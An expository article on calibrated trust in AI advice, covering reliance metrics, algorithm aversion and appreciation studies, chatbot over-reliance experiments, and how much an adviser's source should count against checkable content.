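# Calibrated Trust in AI Advice: Judging Model Outputs on Their Merits

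## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

AI advice is a recommendation, answer or estimate from an AI system that a person may accept, change or reject. Much of it concerns everyday decisions. For example, a driver who is about to call a tow truck on a Friday evening describes an amber engine light to a chatbot, which answers that the car can wait until Monday. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, which in this case could ruin the engine. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. If the car can in fact wait, but the driver ignores the answer because a chatbot supposedly can't know much about engines, the driver pays for an unnecessary tow.

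Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the adviser is on the kind of case in hand. For example, a car-diagnosis system may be very good on warning lights but poor on odd noises, and a driver with calibrated trust would believe it about the lights and doubt it about the noises. A single decision can't show whether the driver's trust is calibrated, because a lucky guess looks the same as sound judgment. Measuring calibration takes many decisions, scored against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome. The scoring method matters because careful and credulous users get the same score on some of the most popular measures.

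### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about how far one can depend on a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. A client may also trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular recommendation is a mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on their advice.

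Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, usually in a survey where they rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." They measure reliance by observing the decisions people make.

### Deciding twice

Most experiments on reliance use the judge-advisor system, a design from older research on advice between people. The participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advice, then answers again. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether the advice changed anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them had people decide in similar steps.

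When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose the driver expects a repair to cost £200, the chatbot estimates £300, and the driver settles on £250. The driver has moved £50 of a possible £100, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the driver ignored the advice, and 1 means the driver adopted it fully. If the advice equals the driver's first estimate, the weight is undefined. This simple measure shows how far people move toward the advice, but not whether they should have moved. In this example, the weight is 0.5 whether the actual bill is £300 or £150.

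Trust can be measured better when questions have a right and a wrong answer. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how two scoring methods treat each combination.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional scoring | Scoring by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
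| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

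Traditional scoring uses only the advice and the final decision. A person who already had the right answer, saw the same answer from the AI and kept it is therefore scored as relying well, even though the advice may have made no difference. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four rows in which the first decision and the advice match, and keep the four in which the person had to choose between them. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional scoring, ten used the newer scoring, and the remaining two sorted all eight rows by whether the advice helped or harmed.

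Two ratios summarise the four rows that remain:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person stood firm ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

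RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Subtracting RAIR from 1 gives the rate of under-reliance on these cases, and subtracting RSR from 1 gives the rate of over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 1 on both, because some of an adviser's errors follow no pattern that a person could notice. Judging individual pieces of advice helps only to the extent that wrong advice looks different from right advice. If none of the errors followed a noticeable pattern, the best policy would be to always follow an adviser that is better than oneself on average and never follow one that is worse.

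The two ratios are easy to misread separately, as the experiment that introduced them shows. In it, 199 online participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a simple kind of text classifier. The researchers picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But a RAIR of 30% means that the same people also kept their first answer in 70% of the cases in which they were wrong and the advice was right. When the advice contradicted them, they kept a wrong answer almost as often as a right one, which looks much more like stubbornness than judgment.

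### What agreement rates and trust surveys miss

The agreement rate is a simpler and common measure. It is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) show how little we can learn from it. They applied many measures to four medical experiments with about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians (the four groups they describe add up to 314). Each clinician made a diagnosis, saw the advice and then gave a final diagnosis. In one experiment, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans, with a simulated AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays, with a real image classifier that was right 78% of the time.

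The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often but relied on it to different degrees. Their final diagnoses matched its advice in 71% of the MRI cases and 72% of the X-ray cases, but the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases and the orthopaedists in 19%. The radiologists agreed with the AI mainly because they had reached the same diagnosis before they saw its answer.

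Campagner and colleagues compute a score for "self-anchoring bias", which compares the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice with the odds that a clinician gives one up. A score of 1 means that both happen equally often. The orthopaedists scored 0.20, so correct advice usually changed their minds when they were wrong. The radiologists scored 6.94, which means they kept a wrong diagnosis roughly seven times as often as they let the AI correct it. Automation bias, the opposite tendency to let wrong advice overturn a correct diagnosis, was low in both groups. Accordingly, the advice doubled the orthopaedists' odds of a correct diagnosis but left the radiologists' odds almost unchanged, at 1.06 times the unaided figure. The experiment was very small, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the contrast is large enough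 to show that the two groups responded differently to correct advice.

People can also agree with an adviser's mistakes. In another of the four experiments, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms with a simulated adviser that was right 70% of the time. They ended up agreeing with it in 79% of cases, and 27% of those agreements were on a wrong diagnosis.

Trust surveys have a different weakness, which is that they may not detect changes in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues explained the AI's advice to half of their participants by highlighting the words that had most influenced the classifier. Those participants switched to correct advice more often than the group without explanations, with a RAIR of 39% against 30%, but their average trust in the AI was almost the same, at 4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

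Surveys do give some information about how people use AI advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. Even a perfect correlation would only let a researcher predict how much advice people take, not whether they take the right advice, which is what calibration concerns.

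### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Two hypothetical users, Anna and Ben, each decide the same 100 yes/no cases with the same adviser, which is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72 | 14 | 78 |
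| Ben | 60 | 4 | 76 |
| Always following | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Ben with the best threshold | about 76 | about 11 | about 85 |

Ben is clearly a better judge of advice than Anna. He follows three quarters of the right answers and only a fifth of the wrong ones, while Anna follows nearly everything, including 14 of the 20 errors. Yet Anna scores higher than Ben, and someone who follows every piece of advice without reading it scores higher than both.

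Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between how well a person can tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice. Suppose that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to a person. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice. Discrimination is how far apart the two kinds seem to the person. It is usually measured by d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in units of the spread within each kind. The acceptance threshold is how convincing advice must seem before the person follows it. A person with excellent discrimination can still have a threshold that is too high or too low.

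Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas. Applied to advice, with H for the share of right advice that a person follows and F for the share of wrong advice, they are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here c is the threshold, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, which is 0 for a share of one half, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. Anna follows 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, so her d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or 0.76. Ben follows 75% and 20%, so his d′ is 0.67 + 0.84, or about 1.5, twice hers. Anna's threshold is −0.90, so she follows advice on weak evidence. Ben's is 0.08, which is close to neutral.

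Ben's neutral threshold lowers his score because this adviser is right four times as often as it is wrong. A neutral threshold would be ideal if right and wrong advice were equally common. Here, Ben should reject an answer only when the signs against it are strong enough to outweigh odds of four to one. If he lowered his threshold to that point (about −0.9) and kept the same discrimination, he would follow about 76 of the 80 right answers and 11 of the 20 wrong ones, and score about 85. He would make more errors of over-reliance than before but far fewer errors overall. With Anna's discrimination, even the best threshold would yield only a little over 80, barely more than following every answer.

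The comparison so far counts following wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally bad. For the driver, following wrong advice is worse, because an engine costs more than a tow. If it costs more than 1.25 times as much as rejecting right advice, Ben does better than both Anna and the blind follower, even though all three behave as before. The right threshold for following advice therefore depends on what each error would cost in the decision at hand.

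An intervention on how people use AI advice can shift their threshold for accepting it or improve their discrimination. Shifting the threshold trades one error for the other. A warning that AI makes mistakes will cut over-reliance and raise under-reliance, and an advertisement for the system will do the reverse. Improving discrimination can reduce both errors at once. A study that reports only less over-reliance, or only a higher score, does not show whether the threshold shifted or discrimination improved.

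Experiments suggest that the threshold often changes while discrimination stays the same. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4, a 2023 model, and had set to be right 70% of the time. A "hit" in this study means spotting a theme that is present, so the threshold is for reporting a theme, not for accepting advice. Participants who got recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than those who worked without AI, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this shift in the kind of error people made.

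*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, another study from 2026, directly measured how often people followed advice. Adding explanations to the advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The study detected no difference between the explanations' effect on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. People who follow more advice will score better whenever the adviser is right more often than they are, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

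*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest collection of evidence, a reanalysis of more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Its ten datasets, most of them from 2019 to 2024, cover medical diagnosis, misinformation, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. Overall, the AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and resisted it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also take too little advice.

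They compare this with a procedure in which nobody receives advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. That procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, and against it in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. Applying the formula above to the pooled rates gives a d′ of 0.43 for people who saw the advice and 0.48 for the tiebreakers. These values are rough because the datasets differ a lot, but they suggest that most of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. This raised accuracy because the AI was right in most of these disputes.

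### Two kinds of loss

Signal detection theory describes how a person handles advice. It does not say how well anyone could have done with the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, supply that yardstick. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and who chooses between the two answers. Four scores then matter:

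- The baseline, R₀, is what the rational decision-maker would earn by always following whichever of the two, the person or the AI, is better on average.
- The benchmark, R, is what the rational decision-maker would earn by choosing afresh in every case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but in the best-chosen cases.
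- The actual score, B, is what the real person earned.

The distance from R₀ to R is all that judging case by case could ever add, and it serves as the unit of measurement:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues define "over-reliance" in their own way, as following the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would when the person's answer and the AI's differ. On their account, a person who follows one piece of advice that turns out to be wrong has not necessarily acted unreasonably. The driver who left the car until Monday because the chatbot is nearly always right about amber lights may have made a good decision and been unlucky.

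The scheme applies to Anna and Ben if we count all 100 cases, not just the disagreements, and assume that both saw the same evidence and that Ben's discrimination is the best it allows. The benchmark is then 85. Ben falls nine points short, all of them reliance loss, because he follows 64 pieces of advice when the ideal is about 87. Anna follows 86, almost exactly the ideal. Someone with Ben's discrimination who followed 86 would score practically 85, so nearly all of the seven points Anna loses are discrimination loss. Urging her to trust the adviser less, or more, would not help her.

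Real participants can resemble Anna. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, and they suspected over-reliance. The participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but correcting this would have gained them very little. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

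In a second reanalysis, of an experiment on predicting rearrest, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw the case and the AI's prediction together. Predicting first seems to have helped them rely on the AI's advice by a more appropriate amount, but not to choose which advice to follow.

Researchers can also use the framework to identify experiments that could not have shown whether participants had good judgment. In a 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by weighing the advice case by case rather than following it every time.

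The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. The main calculations assume that a rational decision-maker could have known the answers in the data, which sets the benchmark as high as possible and makes discrimination loss look large. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter method that groups similar cases, and their conclusions held. The overall approach also assumes a choice between two definite answers where the truth is known. Most other measures make the same assumption, and Raees and Papangelis count this among the main gaps in the field, because generative AI often produces a plan, a draft or an explanation that a person can accept in part.

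## Do people dismiss AI advice or follow it too readily?

People do both, sometimes in the same experiment. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's judgment even when it is better than a person's. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, which may be justified. Automation bias is relying too much on an automated aid.

### Two founding findings

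Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Three groups first went through 15 practice rounds and learned the true result after each one. One group saw only their own forecasts, another only the model's, and the third both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

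The model was the better choice in every group. Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using it, compared with $1.38 by using their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and in a task about air travel, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

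Seeing mistakes damaged confidence in the model more than confidence in people. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only its forecasts. Those who had seen only their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's, rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group. That difference was too small to be statistically reliable. A driver who reacted this way would be quicker to give up on a chatbot than on a mechanic after the same mistake about an engine.

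Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In one of the air travel studies, participants guessed where each US state ranked by number of departing passengers. The control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got six. Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect can't be the whole explanation, though. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

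In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers told some that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from past participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive (0.38 against 0.26).

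Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected the human label to win by 0.14, but the algorithm label won by 0.11. In the control groups of the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, where people had seen no results, participants chose the model more often than the human. Many academics had therefore misread those studies when they cited them as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. The two papers are compatible, since people may start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it when they see it make mistakes.

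People can show algorithm appreciation and still rely too little on the advice. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost exactly right. Yet people who believed it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway towards it. They undervalued the advice, though less than people who thought it came from other participants did.

The human advisers in these experiments were other participants, not experts, so the results do not show that people prefer an algorithm to a doctor or a mechanic. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

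### What the meta-analyses found

Several teams have pooled the many experiments that followed. Most report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among people. Here a positive d means that people favoured AI, and a negative d means that they favoured humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people's preference depends on whether they see AI as more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task calls for attention to them as individuals. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50), which puts the average response to AI at about the 31st percentile of responses to humans if responses follow a bell curve.

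MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. They are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, although AI has matched or beaten people at both. People's views of the same system can also depend on their role. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as an impersonal chore that suits a machine, while an applicant sees it as very personal.

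One weakness is that coders rated each task for capability and personalisation after the fact. The analysis therefore shows that preferences vary with how outsiders see the tasks, which is weaker evidence of what participants were thinking than their own ratings would be.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people across two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans, but the difference was small (d = −0.21). It was smaller in more realistic studies, and it shrank over time and had nearly disappeared in the most recent years. The decline was clearest for judgments of competence and performance. According to a summary of the same title from Esade, Valenzuela's business school, the decline has been especially marked since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Any average that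 includes older experiments will therefore overstate how much people resist AI now.

The two analyses reached conflicting results on robots. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses. The two teams pooled different sets of studies, and the conflict suggests that such fine comparisons depend heavily on which experiments researchers include.

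The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found that people who rated advice without having to act on it showed no significant preference between human and AI content. People who had to decide whether to accept a recommendation generally preferred a human adviser, though less so when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. Someone might therefore rate an AI-written health plan as highly as a doctor's and still be less willing to follow it. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that people showed more appreciation for AI in what they reported than in what they did.

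All these figures compare responses to AI with responses to humans, and a preference for humans isn't always an error. Avoiding AI on a task it does badly is good calibration. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, Irlenbusch (2026) adds that people may refuse AI on principle, for example out of concern for dignity or control over their own decisions. A job applicant may want a human to read their application even while accepting that the software is more accurate.

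### Over-reliance on chatbots

A preference for human advisers does not protect people from wrong advice once a chatbot has given it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Only some had access to AI advice.

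The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The experiments therefore measure how people react to bad advice, not whether AI does more good than harm overall. Stronger models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, but every one tested failed on the hardest question.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

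| How participants got the advice | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
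| Shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, access to AI reduced the number of correct answers by about two thirds. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, not just guessed where they would otherwise have declined to answer. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI were right 28% of the time, close to their stated confidence, but those with AI were right only 10% of the time.

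Participants with money at stake did slightly better. They asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with payment reminders) and got more answers right. Declining a question cost nothing, but they still declined far less often than people without AI and lost money as a result. In the last row of the table, participants with AI answered wrongly 79% of the time and lost an average of about 6.5 cents a question, while those without AI lost less than a cent.

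Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was so poor, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Someone who had often received correct answers about films from chatbots had some reason to believe this one. The experiments show that people did not notice the errors and stopped using the "I don't know" option, which would have protected them, but not that people would be wrong to trust a typical chatbot on a typical question. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people give up "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

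In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the quality of AI advice on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

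The first of three experiments had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They consider it broader than automation bias, which concerns particular errors in using an automated aid.

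Surrender did not lower accuracy overall, however. Averaged across both kinds of puzzle, accuracy was about 51% with AI and 45.8% without, even though the AI was wrong half the time. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by only 14, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. If people behaved the same way regardless of how reliable the AI was, its advice would raise their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The break-even point would be higher for errors that people rarely make unaided.

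Shaw and Nave also tried to reduce surrender. In their third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the AI, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share who followed its right answers rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. Calculated from these shares, d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination, rises from about 0.3 to 1.2. The threshold for accepting advice changed much less. Benk and Miller's participants, by contrast, changed their threshold with no detectable gain in discrimination.

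These values are rough because people chose when to consult the AI and may have consulted it on different puzzles when money was at stake. The experiment also can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Even with both, participants solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the AI was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no AI.

### How both errors occur in one population

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people largely ignored the AI and others often followed it even when it was wrong. Of the 485 participants, 170 consulted it once or never. With unlimited time, they solved 51.5% of the puzzles and did about equally well whether the AI was set to be right or wrong. The other 315 consulted it at least twice and, also with unlimited time, solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Because the AI was right half the time, they averaged about 50%, almost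 the same as the first group. They would have done better than the first group with a more reliable AI and worse with a less reliable one.

Part of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from comparing what people say with what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. A donation has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show over-reliance or under-reliance, but it does show that people can prefer an adviser without acting differently. The gap ran the other way in the marketing meta-analysis, where bystanders rated AI content about as highly as human content, but people who had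 to act on a recommendation preferred a human adviser. People may therefore over-rely on AI even if they tell a survey they distrust it, or under-rely on it even if they report enthusiasm.

The timing of the choice also matters. Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to a forecaster before seeing any of its forecasts for the cases that would determine their pay. Participants had only their opinion of models in general and, in some groups, a record of past errors to go on. In the chatbot experiments, people saw a definite answer to the specific question, often with no sign that it was wrong. The same driver could say they would never let a chatbot diagnose their car, then read a fluent explanation of the amber light and leave the car until Monday.

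People also treat advice differently if they have already committed to an answer. In studies of advice between people, the average person moves only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension investments, most participants moved their first portfolio towards the AI's recommendation but still gave considerable weight to their own judgment. The participants whose decisions Berger and colleagues reanalysed had also answered first, and they rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave required a first answer, so their participants often had no position to defend. An experiment that asks for a first answer seems more likely to find that people resist advice, though differences in tasks and advisers may also explain part of the gap between these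 results.

Accepting or rejecting all advice takes much less effort than checking each piece, so either policy is attractive to someone who is busy or not very interested in the question. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the AI less and did better when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow its wrong answers, but this last result did not recur in the second experiment. In both experiments, people who reported more trust in AI followed it more often.

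The effort needed to check advice depends on the question. Anyone can test the claim that the ball costs 10 cents by adding up the prices, which come to $1.20. Someone who has forgotten the colour of a football kit can't check a chatbot's answer without finding the film or another source. This may be one reason incentives did more for the puzzles than for the film questions, though only the puzzle experiment gave feedback. People seem to respond to visible weaknesses in advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor.

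## Should the source of advice count at all?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. A driver commits it by ignoring a correct answer about an amber engine light because it came from a chatbot. The source of the answer doesn't change the engine's condition, which determines whether the repair can wait until Monday.

The case for ignoring the source is strongest when the adviser gives reasons that a person can assess. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes deferring to an adviser from being moved by the adviser's reasons. Most people who believe a physicist's statement that there are more than four phases of matter are deferring, because they have no way to verify it. Someone who decides against an expensive mountain bike because a friend points out that their ride to work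 is only five flat miles can assess that reason themselves, so how much the friend knows about bikes hardly matters. People can even reasonably accept a good argument from someone they believe to be a liar.

The case for considering the source is that people can't check most of what they hear, and a track record is evidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that medical advice should be treated differently depending on whether it comes from a doctor or an anonymous blog. Doctors' advice is right more often, which is a reason to trust it more. A chatbot's track record on warning lights is evidence in the same way.

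Judging advice by its source is a mistake only if the source has no bearing on whether the advice is right, or if it becomes an excuse for ignoring better evidence. "AI" is too broad a term to describe a source well, since it covers both the simple text classifier that advised people on hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment and the large language models of 2026. The relevant track record is that of a particular system on a particular kind of question.

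### Weighing the source against the content

Bayes' rule shows how much the source should matter once a person has also examined the content. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after a check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of this result if the answer is right ÷ chance of this result if the answer is wrong

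Suppose adviser A is right 90% of the time and adviser B 60% of the time. Before any check, the odds that an answer is right are 9 for A and 1.5 for B. A weak check, such as reading the answer for obvious mistakes, might pass 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, which raises the odds to 17.1 for A and 2.85 for B. A strong check might also pass 95% of right answers but only 0.1% of wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of 950. The table converts the odds into the chance that an answer is right.

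| Result of the check | Adviser A | Adviser B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Passes the weak check | 94% | 74% | 20 |
| Passes the strong check | 99.99% | 99.93% | 0.06 |
| Fails the weak check | 47% | 13% | 34 |
| Fails the strong check | 31% | 7% | 24 |

Once an answer passes the strong check, its source hardly matters. The odds for A are six times the odds for B, as in every row, but both answers are now almost certainly correct. Out of 100,000 passing answers from each, about 12 of A's and 70 of B's would be wrong. That difference matters only to someone who acts on a huge number of answers or for whom one error would be a disaster.

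The source still matters a lot after a failure, because both checks also reject 5% of right answers. An answer from A that fails the weak check is about as likely to be right as wrong and deserves a second look, while one from B is probably wrong.

These figures assume that the person has carried out the check. Often the adviser only reports the evidence, and the person has to take the adviser's word for it. Hahn and colleagues argue that the strength of the content and the reliability of the source then multiply, and they found this pattern in two experiments on how people judge arguments. A chatbot's claim that 50 studies support a treatment is strong evidence if the chatbot reports studies accurately, but no evidence if it invents them. Impressive content, including a long list of references, therefore makes the source matter more until someone looks up the studies.

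### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics has an unusually strong check in formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do nearly all of this work, and the most popular program among mathematicians is Lean.

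On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

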